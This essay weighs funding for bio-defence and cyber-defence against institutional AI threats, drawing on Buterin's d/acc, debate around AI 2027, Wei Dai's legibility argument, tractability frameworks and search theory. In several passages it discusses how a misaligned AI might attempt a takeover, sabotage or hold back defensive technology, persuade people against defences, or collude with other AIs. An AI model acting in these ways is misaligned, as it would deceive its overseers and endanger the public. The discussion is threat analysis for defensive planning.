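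Deterrence works much less well on an AI with little to lose. If it expects engineers to retrain it next month, it may value its present position at only 20, and then a 70% chance of success is more than enough to justify an attempt. Deterrence also leaves a powerful AI in place. An AI that gives up on using pathogens can keep gaining influence through contracts and advice, so good bio-defence might save billions of lives by turning a violent takeover into a peaceful one, but people would still lose control.

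### What the defences depend on

Buterin names three preconditions for protecting more than a small community of hobbyists:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
- Consensus-1 can't hack the defences of every other country or city and disable them immediately.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control the world's information so thoroughly that nobody wants to put work into defence.

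Local control of security is a matter of law, procurement and command. Buterin thinks governments might all come to depend on Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, or they might choose locally developed open-source systems. He says people need to make the right choice, but says little about how to get them to make it.

The condition on information is about public judgement. Buterin worries that an AI could convince people that they don't need defences and that anyone who builds them is a criminal. He wants a less uniform internet, and AI on people's own devices that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on a phone for dubious links and rumours. He concedes that getting everyone to use such tools would be very hard, so he would settle at first for politicians,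 civil servants and some corporate staff. It is uncertain whether the tools would work. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades people in conversation, but their results don't show how much an AI adviser would protect the listener.

Buterin's case for bio-defence therefore depends partly on dealing with the threats that critics accuse d/acc of neglecting. If a country has handed its security services to a single AI supplier, or its people trust an AI that tells them not to worry, the country may never switch on its sensors. This is a good argument for spending something on institutions but not for moving money out of bio-defence, because each kind of work is worth more if the other succeeds. The preconditions matter much less against weaker attackers. A terrorist group doesn't control the police or the news, so filters would work against it even in a badly governed country.

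Buterin is more optimistic about defending against hacking than many security professionals, who think the best anyone can do is patch flaws quickly as they turn up. He expects that once everybody has AI that is good at finding flaws, programmers will find them before releasing their software, and attackers will have few left to use. He admits that an attacker who gets such a tool first will do a lot of damage in the meantime. His evidence includes a falling number of bugs per thousand lines of code, but he took that trend from a survey compiled by an AI research tool, so it deserves little weight.

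He expects some flaws to survive because people's intentions are complicated and hard to put into a specification. He doesn't think this applies to a question as simple as whether an attacker can take over the systems that keep people alive, but it does apply to many systems that matter in a power grab. Perfectly secure code wouldn't settle whether an army's robots should put the president or the law first.

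Cyber-defence still helps on other routes. It would make it harder for a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI to break into an army's machines. Buterin also points out that technology for checking that a chip is secure could help countries verify a treaty limiting the most advanced AI hardware. If the treaty slowed AI down, people would have more time to deal with every other threat, including those that involve no hacking.

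### Who would build them

The day after Buterin's essay came out, Kokotajlo (2025) republished it on LessWrong with his comments, under the title *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed with much of it. He too opposes building a single dominant AI and hoping that it stays friendly, and he accepts that longer timelines would leave more room for defences. He also suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one in his story.

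But he argued that while Buterin's preconditions might be enough to prevent a sudden, total victory, they wouldn't stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. France could protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers and still face an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories.

He also doubts that a friendly second-strongest AI would exist. He imagines the leading companies and their AIs absorbing, recruiting or crushing their rivals during 2028. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects that the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would put a careful company more than three months behind. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, since a takeover and building physical defences would both take years. Davidson thinks Buterin's view should make people more hopeful about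 a world in which only one company solves alignment, and more wary of merging all the projects into one.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski, also commenting on Kokotajlo's post, questioned who would make the defences. In *AI 2027*, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so the defensive technology would have to come from them. If some device could block their takeover, they could fail to invent it, or they could produce a poor version. Adding more companies might not help, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. A commenter called Viliam imagined an AI selling filters that stop every virus except the one it means to use, while making people who prepare for disasters look ridiculous.

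Davidson thought that people might catch an AI doing this. Staff at OpenBrain, the story's fictional company, could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and get a separate list from human experts. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have grounds for suspicion and could train the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo replied that if OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrated power, they would be developing better ways to govern the company and lobbying to make them compulsory. They aren't, but most people don't see that as proof of anything, because there is no consensus that they should. An AI could likewise fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and leave out the ones that would stop it.

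Lukas Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors on AI-enabled coups, disagreed with part of the analogy. He argued that OpenAI can ignore a few non-profits but would struggle to ignore the US government and most of civil society, and that OpenBrain's AI would find the company's staff similarly hard to ignore if they all applied pressure together. Kokotajlo accepted this, saying he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and were more worried about China, terrorists and competitors. The success of AI-built bio-defence may therefore depend on another institutional question, whether a company's leaders are willing to distrust their own AI.

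Demski's objection is weaker against defences that people build before AI does most of the work. An engineer can measure the output of an ultraviolet lamp or test a filter with harmless particles without having to trust a superintelligence. An immune therapy that only an AI understood would be much harder to check. Funders therefore have a good reason to prefer simple, legible defences and to install them early. Favouring air filters because they are easy to check may be a bias, but in this case it also helps protect funders from sabotage.

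Some of the other replies were about human behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied before reading Buterin's essay. He asked those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before cases appeared. He added that even Covid hadn't led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. His examples are good reasons to doubt that people will build defences in time without a deliberate effort, though they don't show that defences fail once people have them.

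Finnveden also argued that several misaligned AIs might join forces and divide the world between them. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't betray the others to humans for a reward. He suggested that humans could use courts and contracts to make their promises believable, while AIs plotting a takeover would be planning to break the law and would have trouble trusting each other. Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer AIs a large enough share of future resources. If Davidson is right, courts that enforce promises made to AIs could do as much to prevent an attack as a stockpile of vaccines.

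Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, with one page on defences that people can start building now, one on where events diverge from *AI 2027*, and up to three on how misaligned AIs that leaders already trust still fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck. For instance, nobody in the story can build an AI that resists superhuman persuasion until 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. Donors could ask applicants for a similar account, including who will own the defence, who can switch it off, and whether it still works if the maker's AI turns out to be hostile.

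### Does defence have to work everywhere?

Barnett and Scher argue that defensive acceleration could prevent catastrophe by itself only if it were effective "in all relevant domains", so that people could block every weapon of mass destruction. They don't expect this, because some technologies are much easier to use as weapons than to defend against. Biology may be one of them. The germs in *AI 2027* spread by themselves, but people have to organise a vaccination campaign. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Dario Amodei on the "asymmetry between attack and defense in biology".

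The same post gives a good reason to invest in bio-defence anyway, which is that other controls will fail. Governments will find it hard to regulate the safety features of every desktop machine that makes DNA, but it would be much harder to start a pandemic with one if everyone could easily get vaccines and treatments.

How much the all-domains objection matters depends on the attacker. A superintelligence with many weapons can choose whichever faces the weakest defence. If it has a 40% chance of succeeding by hacking and a 10% chance with a germ, cutting the germ's chance to 1% makes people no safer, because the AI would have chosen hacking anyway. A human group usually has fewer choices. A cult with one trained microbiologist can't easily become a team of hackers, so better bio-defence would reduce the danger from that cult whatever happened to computer security.

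Buterin's argument from deterrence has the opposite pattern, since it applies best to a powerful AI with a lot to lose. Barnett and Scher point out that threats of retaliation don't work on suicide terrorists, so defenders would have to stop their weapons. Good filters might both deter the AI and block the terrorist's germ, but a funder should expect different amounts of protection from the two effects.

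Barnett and Scher accept that defence might prevent some disasters, and suggest strengthening it with controls on the supply of dangerous technology, which would need much more government involvement. Their standard becomes even harder to meet if the relevant domains include takeovers without weapons. They note that a power grab could still happen in a world with many AI companies, since someone might use extortion, and they list preventing power grabs among their research questions on defensive acceleration.

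Wei Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes the idea that AI risk is *disjunctive*, meaning that things can go wrong in many separate ways. He suggests that a short pause in AI development may therefore be worth surprisingly little compared with a long one. To illustrate, suppose that society faces five independent dangers and has a 50% chance of surviving each. Its chance of surviving them all is about 3%. Removing one danger raises this to about 6%, while removing the last remaining danger raises it from 50% to 100%.

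By the same arithmetic, bio-defence achieves less if nobody deals with the other dangers, and a perfect safeguard against coups would also achieve less in a world with no protection from pandemics. This doesn't settle which danger a funder should tackle first, but it does suggest that success against pandemics makes later work on institutions more valuable, because a pandemic is then less likely to undo that work.

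### Defences that need a strong protector

Some defences might make an institutional threat worse. A network that identifies infected people within hours could also help a government keep track of its opponents, whereas a building's air filter collects no information about anyone. Buterin's design would notify the infected person, and whether it also notified the state would depend on who ran it. The test-and-quarantine step accounts for the factor of 3 in his estimate, so a country that rejected such a network for good political reasons would have much weaker protection.

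Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep", protecting potential victims, to ones that hunt down attackers. He argues that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack, but would gain much less from thousands of separately owned filters. This argument links the two kinds of threat unusually directly. It follows from his claim in *d/acc* that where defence is hard, the result is probably a period of conflict and eventually rule by the strongest.

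Kokotajlo likes the principle but thinks people sometimes have no choice. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everybody body armour wouldn't be feasible. Barnett and Scher also take surveillance seriously, and ask whether AI monitors could watch for dangerous activity and then have their memories wiped, so that no human saw the private details. They mention monitoring DNA synthesis as a narrower measure that could reduce some biological risks at little cost. For a funder worried about concentrated power, the narrower measure is safer, since a register of DNA orders would be of little use to a would-be dictator.

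### When solving a visible problem might backfire

Success against a legible threat could itself do harm if Wei Dai's warning about AI safety research, which came up earlier, also applies to society's defences. His argument in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* has four steps:

1. Company leaders and policymakers can see and understand some safety problems. They are unlikely to deploy a powerful AI, or let others deploy it, while those problems look unsolved.
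2. They can't see or understand certain other problems, so they will probably go ahead even if nobody has solved them.
3. Solving a visible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the hidden problems, some of which could be catastrophic.

The third step needs a qualification, because if leaders are waiting for several solutions, only the last one to arrive determines the deployment date. Suppose they are waiting for protection against bioweapons, expected in 2028, and a reliable way to control AI, expected in 2030. Finishing the bioweapons protection a year early wouldn't bring deployment forward.

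Readers mostly criticised the first step. One called it "the halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Another expected companies under competitive pressure to deploy an AI even if somebody had clearly shown that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic problems. A third thought that Anthropic would hardly delay a model if the document setting out how it should behave was poor, so improving that document would make the model safer without making it arrive sooner.

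Dai would answer this by replacing "legible" problems with problems that are likely to delay deployment, and then making the same argument. The argument still holds, but it applies to far less work. A researcher has to find out what would make a company wait, and some very visible problems won't qualify. OpenAI paused some training after the break-ins of 2026, which suggests that serious incidents can qualify, at least for a while.

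If competition forces companies to deploy AI regardless of the risks, Dai's warning is much weaker, because solving a visible problem would make the AI safer without changing the deployment date. But the same pressure would also weaken his preferred remedy, which is to help leaders understand the hidden problems. Leaders who ignore obvious dangers because a rival is close behind would probably ignore newly explained ones too.

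Some critics objected to the form of the argument. One distrusted any reasoning that tells people not to do something good because others will react badly, and gave the stock reply that "good things are good". Dai responded that people who build more powerful AI could defend their work the same way, since everyone would eventually like AI that is both capable and safe. In a footnote, he considered Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as getting present-day models to follow instructions, to learn the skills they need for a less legible one. The same could be true of public health, where officials who learn to run a trustworthy disease-monitoring system might be better at supervising other powerful technology.

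Dai's argument applies only weakly to society's defences, since few of them affect when a company releases a model. His examples of legible problems include an AI that helps terrorists build bioweapons on demand, but this concerns how a model behaves, and a company can delay the release until it has fixed the problem. Even so, one reader wrote that the essay had led them to care slightly less about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats involving AI, which would be a mistake for someone who works on air quality.

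The main exception is *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's supervision. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that releasing a model that makes bioweapons easy to build would lead to many deaths, because the necessary defences aren't in place. Much better screening of DNA orders would reduce the danger, and sufficiently advanced bio-defence would eventually remove it. A developer who had held back a model because of this danger could then release it sooner. In this case, bio-defence might speed up the spread of powerful AI, as Dai predicts in the third step.

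People disagree about whether earlier open release would be harmful. Buterin thinks that spreading AI widely helps to maintain a balance of power, and his first precondition depends on nobody controlling all the security forces. If he is right, bio-defence would also help against power grabs by making open release safer. In a comment on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, someone who appears to be Dai expects spreading AI power to make almost every problem on his list worse, and asks why the average person should be more concerned about deep philosophical questions than the head of an AI company is. Buterin is mainly worried about one actor dominating everyone else, and Dai about people making irreversible decisions before they understand them, so early release could reduce the first danger and worsen the second.

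It is also unclear which institutional threats count as illegible in Dai's sense. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with him, describes illegible problems as crucial issues that "aren't on almost anyone's radar". Gradual disempowerment no longer quite fits that description. One commenter on Dai's essay observed that some people find the danger obvious, while others think it disappears once alignment is solved. Dai's argument depends on what leaders think, and leaders in the second group could still deploy AI without worrying about gradual disempowerment.

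Bio-defence has a large advantage over most AI safety research in this debate because it saves lives whether or not AI ever tries to take over. Filters and vaccines also protect people from natural diseases and from laboratory accidents that involve no AI. Anyone arguing that such a defence does more harm than good would have to show that it made dangerous AI arrive sooner, by enough to outweigh the lives saved.

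Invented numbers can illustrate what that would take. Suppose a defence halves the yearly chance of a catastrophic pandemic from 1% to 0.5%, which lowers the total chance over ten years by about 4.7 percentage points. Suppose it also brings deployment forward by a month, and losing that month raises the chance of a permanent loss of human control by 0.2 points. The defence would still be worthwhile for anyone who thought such a loss less than about 23 times as bad as the pandemic. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the very distant future, would put the ratio far higher and might reject the defence on these numbers. But they would first need a reason to believe that the defence would bring deployment forward. That is at least plausible for open-weight models and DNA screening. A lamp in a hospital ward probably wouldn't change the deployment date at all, and in that case even a very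 high ratio would be no reason not to install it.

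## When tractability is a good reason to favour a threat

The last premise of the charge against d/acc is that an extra dollar would do more good against institutional threats than against pandemics and hacking. That depends on how much the dollar would reduce each threat as well as how large each threat is, so defenders of d/acc can fairly appeal to tractability. But tractability is a limited justification, and donors can easily mistake other conveniences for it.

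### Three factors that multiply

Effective altruists often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, developed this approach around 2013, and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it exact definitions in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses those definitions, though it prefers the names "scale" and "solvability" for the first two:

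- *Importance* is the good done for each percent of the problem that people solve.
- *Tractability* is the percentage of the problem that they solve for each percent by which resources increase.
- *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases resources.

When a donor multiplies scale, tractability and neglectedness, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. If tractability is zero, the product is zero, so a threat that no amount of money could reduce should get no money, however large and neglected it is.

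Tractability in this formula is measured per percentage increase in resources, and a given sum is a much larger percentage of a small field's budget than of a large one's. In an invented example, two threats are equally bad. Pandemic defence gets $1 billion a year, and doubling that would remove 10% of the threat. Work on an institutional threat gets $10 million, and doubling that would remove only 1%. An extra $1 million increases pandemic spending by 0.1% and removes about 0.01% of the threat. The same $1 million increases institutional spending by 10% and removes about 0.1%, so it does ten times as much good there even though the institutional threat is one-tenth as tractable. A defence of present spending therefore has to consider how much each field already receives, as well as which threat is more tractable.

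Critics can misuse the formula too. An estimate of how much of a threat an extra million dollars would remove already accounts for neglectedness, so critics who then give the threat a bonus for being neglected count it twice. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight. 80,000 Hours itself warns that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for neglecting the problem.

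80,000 Hours also warns that most work on some problems comes from people with other goals. Judges, journalists and election officials make it harder to seize power, and few of them are thinking about AI. 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect effort out of its neglectedness score and lowers the solvability score instead, because these people will already have tried many of the promising ideas. An institutional threat that only a few dozen specialists work on directly may therefore be less tractable than it looks.

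The way donors define problems can also decide which one looks most pressing. 80,000 Hours observes that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. A donor who compares germs in classroom air with the loss of human influence over civilisation is likewise comparing a narrow problem with a broad one. It would be fairer to compare classroom air filters with an equally narrow proposal, such as a rule that military AI must refuse illegal orders.

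### How much tractability can vary

80,000 Hours scores solvability by how much of a problem people would solve if they doubled the direct effort on it. Its scale runs from 0.01% to 100%, a ten-thousandfold range. But the AI researcher Thomas Kwa has argued that problems people seriously consider seldom differ in tractability by more than a factor of about 100.

Kwa assumes that returns are *logarithmic*, which means that every doubling of total resources solves about the same share of the problem. His baseline is a problem that each doubling has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. For example, he would give humanity much better than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars with 1,000 times the present resources. A single doubling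 would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and large neglected problems are rarely that easy. On this reasoning, most such problems, if they can be solved at all, fall within a 100-fold range of tractability.

His assumption about returns has some support. Cotton-Barratt considers one-off problems whose difficulty nobody can guess even to the nearest power of ten. He says these might include lobbying for systemic change. He assumes that such a problem is solved all at once when spending reaches a certain threshold, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall within each power of ten in the plausible range. If the smallest plausible cost is x and the largest is y, the chance of success after spending z is log(z/x) / log(y/x).

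For a problem that might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion to solve, this formula gives each doubling a 10% chance of success, which happens to match Kwa's baseline. The formula also suggests that a problem could be much less tractable if money might not solve it at all. If there is a 90% chance that no amount would work, the chance per doubling falls from 10% to 1%.

Fields with many separate problems can show the same pattern for a different reason. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems vary widely in difficulty and that the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If people solve the easy ones first, each new batch takes about ten times the resources of the one before and does about the same good. He applies this to lobbying for a set of related policies as well as to research. But he warns that the pattern may not hold near the beginning or end of a field,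 and work on AI-enabled power grabs is near its beginning.

Kwa allows for large exceptions. Hauling away a pile of rubbish costs about the same per load from start to finish, so its returns aren't logarithmic. Other problems have no solution, lack a plan, or need a huge minimum investment. Doubling the budget for a Covid vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for doses for billions of people. Attempts to change the long-term course of a culture might differ in tractability by a factor of far more than 100, since nobody has much evidence about which of them work at all.

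Even so, Kwa's range is a useful check on both sides. If a donor thinks an institutional threat is three times as important as pandemics and equally neglected, pandemics come out ahead if they are a little over three times as tractable, which is quite believable. If she instead thinks the institutional threat is three times as important and 100 times as neglected, pandemics would have to be more than 300 times as tractable, and she would need a specific reason to believe that.

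80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another only when its scores favour that problem by a factor of about 100, and it considers anything under about 30 a close call. Many arguments over tractability will concern differences that small.

### When to search under the lamp

Abraham Kaplan thought the drunk in the streetlight story might have good reason to start looking under the lamp. Search theory, the mathematics of looking for lost things, can be used to work out when he should start there and when he should leave.

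Suppose there is a 20% chance that his keys are under the lamp and an 80% chance that they are in the dark. If he searches the right place for an hour, he has a 90% chance of finding them under the lamp but only a 10% chance in the dark. His chance of finding them in the first hour is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 if he searches under the lamp and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if he searches in the dark. He should start under the lamp, even though the keys are probably in the dark.

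If he finds nothing in that hour, the chance that the keys are under the lamp falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%, by Bayes' theorem. Another hour there now has about a 0.02 chance of success, compared with about 0.10 for an hour in the dark, so he should search in the dark next.

Mathematicians have proved that a searcher will find the keys in the shortest time on average by always looking next in the place with the highest value of p × q / t (Lidbetter, 2025, *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*). Here p is the current probability that the keys are there, q is the chance of finding them in one look if they are, and t is the time the look takes. Ease of search counts twice, since good light raises q and shortens t. The probability p also counts, and the searcher has to revise it after every failed look.

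If the drunk follows the rule, he spends his first hour under the lamp and the next fifteen in the dark before a second hour under the lamp becomes worthwhile. After those sixteen hours, he has about an 82% chance of having found his keys. If he stays under the lamp the whole time, his chance can never exceed 20%. Avoiding the lamp entirely because he is worried about the streetlight effect is a smaller mistake, but it still lowers his chance after sixteen hours to about 65%.

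A strong belief that the keys are under the lamp would not justify staying there for long. If the drunk began 95% sure of it and followed the rule, he would move into the dark after three failed hours, because a good search that finds nothing is strong evidence that the keys are elsewhere. He could still go wrong by refusing to update, or by choosing his starting probability because he wanted to stay in the light.

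An honest searcher's probabilities can be wrong too. Liang Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, gives examples in which the best plan according to the searcher's beliefs isn't the one most likely to find the target. He also shows that when experts disagree, making one plan from their blended beliefs can work less well than making a plan from each expert's beliefs and combining the plans. This is a reason to have several funders with different views about which threats matter rather than a single consensus.

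Some threats, unlike lost keys, involve people who choose where to hide them. Lidbetter describes a hider who picks places so that each is an equally good place for the searcher to look first. With the drunk's chances of detection, this hider would put the keys under the lamp 10% of the time and in the dark 90%. (This isn't always the hider's best strategy.) Someone who planned to build a secret loyalty into an AI would likewise prefer methods that auditors don't check. A funder should therefore expect schemers to concentrate where searching is hard. Nobody is hiding gradual disempowerment, so she has no such reason to expect that threat to be larger than it looks.

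Unlike the drunk, who leaves the streetlight because his search has failed, a funder of defences may have to leave a tractable threat because her grants have succeeded. Once every hospital in a city has clean air, the next filter has to go somewhere less crowded, where it will prevent fewer infections. In both cases, another hour or dollar spent in the same place is worth less than before, and the mistake is to ignore this.

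### How to split the money

Tractability can outweigh probability without justifying giving everything to one threat. Suppose takeover route A has a 2% chance of happening and route B has an 8% chance. Another $100 million would remove a tenth of the danger from A, or 0.2 percentage points, but only a hundredth of the danger from B, or 0.08 points. A donor with $100 million should spend it on A, although B is four times as likely.

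The next $100 million spent on A will probably do less. If returns are logarithmic, the good done by an extra dollar is proportional to the route's probability times the effectiveness of the work, divided by the total already spent on that route. If work on A is 10 times as effective as work on B, multiplying by the probabilities gives 2 × 10 = 20 for A and 8 × 1 = 8 for B. An extra dollar does equal good on both routes when total spending is split 20 to 8, so the best split is about 71% for A and 29% for B.

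That split applies to the combined spending of all funders. Suppose other people already spend $900 million on A and $10 million on B, and that the ratio of 10 to 1 describes the effect of equal percentage increases. An extra dollar does good in proportion to 20/900 on A and 8/10 on B, so it does 36 times as much good on B. Our donor should then give her whole $100 million to B, which would still have less than its share. The same beliefs about probability and effectiveness can therefore support opposite grants, depending on what others have funded. The logarithmic formula may well exaggerate how much the first few million dollars would achieve in a new field, but it would have to exaggerate by a factor of 36 to make the two routes equal.

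Different kinds of defence might also depend on each other. According to *When causes multiply*, a donor should fund whichever cause does the most good per dollar if the causes' benefits add up. If the benefits multiply, she should divide her money in proportion to the causes' *elasticities*, meaning the percentage by which the final result improves when spending on each cause goes up by 1%. The benefits of bio-defence and work on institutions may partly multiply, since Buterin's defences need a public willing to use them.

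### Why rough estimates deserve a discount

All these calculations start from an estimate of what a grant would achieve, and for institutional work that estimate is often a guess. Karnofsky argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that donors should not take such guesses at face value, even when the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high.

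Karnofsky illustrates the point with restaurants. Most people would trust one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate builds this caution into its rankings by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 when he wrote. Under the same rule, the restaurant with three perfect reviews would score about 3.97 and the one with 200 reviews about 4.70.

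For grants, Karnofsky recommends combining each estimate with a *prior*, which is what the donor would have expected of a similar project before seeing the estimate. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the best guess is a weighted average of the prior's middle value and the estimate. Each is weighted by one divided by the square of its standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible values spread around the middle one.

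Suppose that projects typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 3 for a well-studied project, with an error of 1, gets the same weight as the prior, so the adjusted value is 2. An estimate of 10 for a speculative project, with an error of 5, gets 1/25 of the prior's weight, so the adjusted value is (1 + 10/25) / (1 + 1/25), or about 1.3. The well-studied project is the better choice, even though the speculative project's raw estimate was more than three times as high.

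Donors need this adjustment even more when they pick the highest of many rough estimates, because that estimate is likely to be too high. This problem is known as the *optimizer's curse*, and Coverage Critic (2019) treats Karnofsky's method as one proposed solution.

A preference for measurable threats can be rational. If two projects both look ten times better than average and one estimate is much more reliable, a donor should choose that one. Karnofsky adds that if donors ranked charities by rough estimates alone, a charity would have good reason to announce that it worked on the most valuable problem and then disclose as little as possible about its results.

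But the discount pulls an estimate towards the prior, not towards zero. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord noted that this means adjusting below-average estimates upwards. Suppose a grantmaker's rough impression is that a project to strengthen parliamentary oversight of AI would achieve nothing, and that this impression has an error of 5. With the same prior as before, she should raise her estimate from 0 to about 0.96, which is almost the average. If she has no better information, she has hardly any grounds for ranking the project below a typical grant.

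The result also depends on the shape of the prior. Ord objected that bell curves, and their close relatives, are wrong for some of the cases Karnofsky had in mind. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extremely good projects are rare but much more common than a bell curve allows. For a simple version, suppose that one project in 82 is worth 10 and all the others are worth about 0.89. The average is still 1 and the standard deviation is still 1, but the ranking reverses:

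| Raw estimate | Error | Adjusted value, bell-curve prior | Adjusted value, prior with rare big successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Under the new prior, the project with an estimate of 3 is almost certainly an ordinary one whose estimate came out too high. The speculative project is probably ordinary too, but its chance of about 6% of being one of the rare successes is enough to put it ahead. Real projects vary more than the two types in this example, but it still shows that a donor needs some idea of how often speculative work succeeds spectacularly to discount it correctly.

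Nobody knows the right prior for institutional defence. The choice of prior matters a great deal even in global health, where there is much more evidence, as David Barry showed in another comment on Karnofsky's post. He started from a published figure of roughly $100 per life saved for treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, and assumed that it described a project in the top 5%. He calculated that a donor should expect to pay about $4,500 per life saved if the cost-effectiveness of most charities in the field spans four powers of ten, and about $260 if it spans one. Karnofsky accepts that formal priors are hard to justify and prefers to state his intuition openly and let others criticise it. That may be the best anyone can do, but a donor whose intuitions come mostly from public health will tend to find public health projects more convincing.

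### Paying to find out

As well as reducing a threat, a grant can help funders learn. 80,000 Hours calls this benefit the *value of information* and thinks it is greatest for problems nobody has tried to solve, since they may turn out to be easier than they look.

A trial can be very valuable even when it will probably fail. Spending $100 million on route B would remove 0.08 percentage points of danger on average. That average might come from a 10% chance that the money removes a tenth of the danger (0.8 points) and a 90% chance that it removes nothing. Suppose a $5 million pilot would show which is true. If the pilot succeeds, the donor spends her remaining $95 million on B and removes 0.76 points. If it fails, she spends the $95 million on A and removes 0.19. Her average result is 0.1 × 0.76 + 0.9 × 0.19, or about 0.25 points, compared with 0.2 if she had put everything into A. With these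 numbers, the pilot would be worthwhile at any price up to about $23 million.

This is a strong argument for small grants to institutional projects, but it assumes that the pilot gives a clear answer. A trial of military robots that refuse illegal orders might give one within months. After five years of seminars on democratic resilience, the donor might know no more about what another $95 million would achieve. So measurability matters here too, and funders should prefer institutional projects whose results could show that the funders were wrong.

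They may also underinvest in pilots because everyone shares the results. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) models this problem. Several people choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds. After the first round, everyone sees how the chosen projects turned out and can copy the best one. This normally works well because people try different projects and share what they find. But if they know from the start that one project is fairly good, they may all choose it and discover nothing.

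Suppose five funders each choose one of five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. If the funders know only these odds, they each try a different project in the first round and get 3 on average. In the second round they all move to the best project found and get about 8 each, for a total of about 11. Now suppose everybody knows from the start that one project is worth 5. A funder who chooses it twice gets 10. If she explores alone, she gets 3 on average in the first round and 6 in the second, for a total of 9. Every funder therefore chooses the known project. They each get 10 instead of about 11, and their chance of finding a project worth 10 drops from 67% to zero.

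Hoelzemann and colleagues then had people play a similar game online. Telling players about a middling option cut the group's earnings by 5% and its chance of finding the best option by 56%. Telling them about a poor option had no significant effect, and telling them about an excellent one helped.

They found the same pattern in research on the genetics of 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a promising but second-rate gene for a disease before 2000, they were 16 percentage points less likely to make a major breakthrough on it afterwards than if all the early finds had been poor. On average, the second-rate find delayed a breakthrough by 2.8 years. Diseases with such finds might differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also used the fact that scientists tend to start with genes that humans share with mice, which are cheaper to study. This makes it partly a matter of luck whether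 a disease's early finds are promising, and the result held up when the researchers took advantage of that. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it is much easier to tell how valuable a gene is than how valuable a grant to a think tank is. Still, the paper is unusually direct evidence that the streetlight effect can hold back a whole field.

It also complicates the charge of bias. The players in the model are rational, have accurate information and don't prefer vivid or measurable projects, but each would rather let someone else do the exploring. If the same thing happens among funders of defence, urging them to correct their biases won't help much. They would do better to agree on a joint fund for untried projects, or to reward whoever goes first. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that the effect weakened where latecomers earned less than pioneers. Philanthropists don't usually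 lose anything by copying a good idea, so they may be especially prone to this effect.

### Telling good judgement from bias

Evidence of tractability has to link the work to a reduction in the threat, for example a trial in which filters lowered infections or a case in which a legal safeguard stopped an official from abusing his power. People often cite fundability or measurability instead, but a skilled team and a budget show only that somebody can spend the money, as with BioWatch's air samplers.

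Ease of measurement should affect a funder's estimate only by making it more reliable, and that can count against a project. Suppose careful trials put the value of a defence at 0.5, with an error of 0.1. With Karnofsky's prior of 1, the adjusted value is about 0.51, so the project is clearly below average. An untested project with nothing known against it should rank higher. A funder who still prefers the tested project because it is "evidence-based" is rewarding the quality of the evidence and ignoring the result. She would also be wrong to discount a speculative estimate for its uncertainty and then reject the project for being speculative, because that counts the same uncertainty against it twice.

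Legibility, vividness, measurability and fundability may therefore properly influence a grant through the funder's estimate of how far the money would reduce the threat, including how reliable that estimate is. Any influence beyond that is bias. A foundation could look for it in its own decisions:

1. Before choosing, staff estimate how much each project would reduce its threat per dollar. They include the cost of assessing and supervising the project, discount rough estimates, and add the value of anything the project would teach them.
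2. They pair projects that have nearly equal scores but differ in how easy they are to explain, picture or measure.
3. After the grants are decided, they count how often the more convenient project in each pair got the money.

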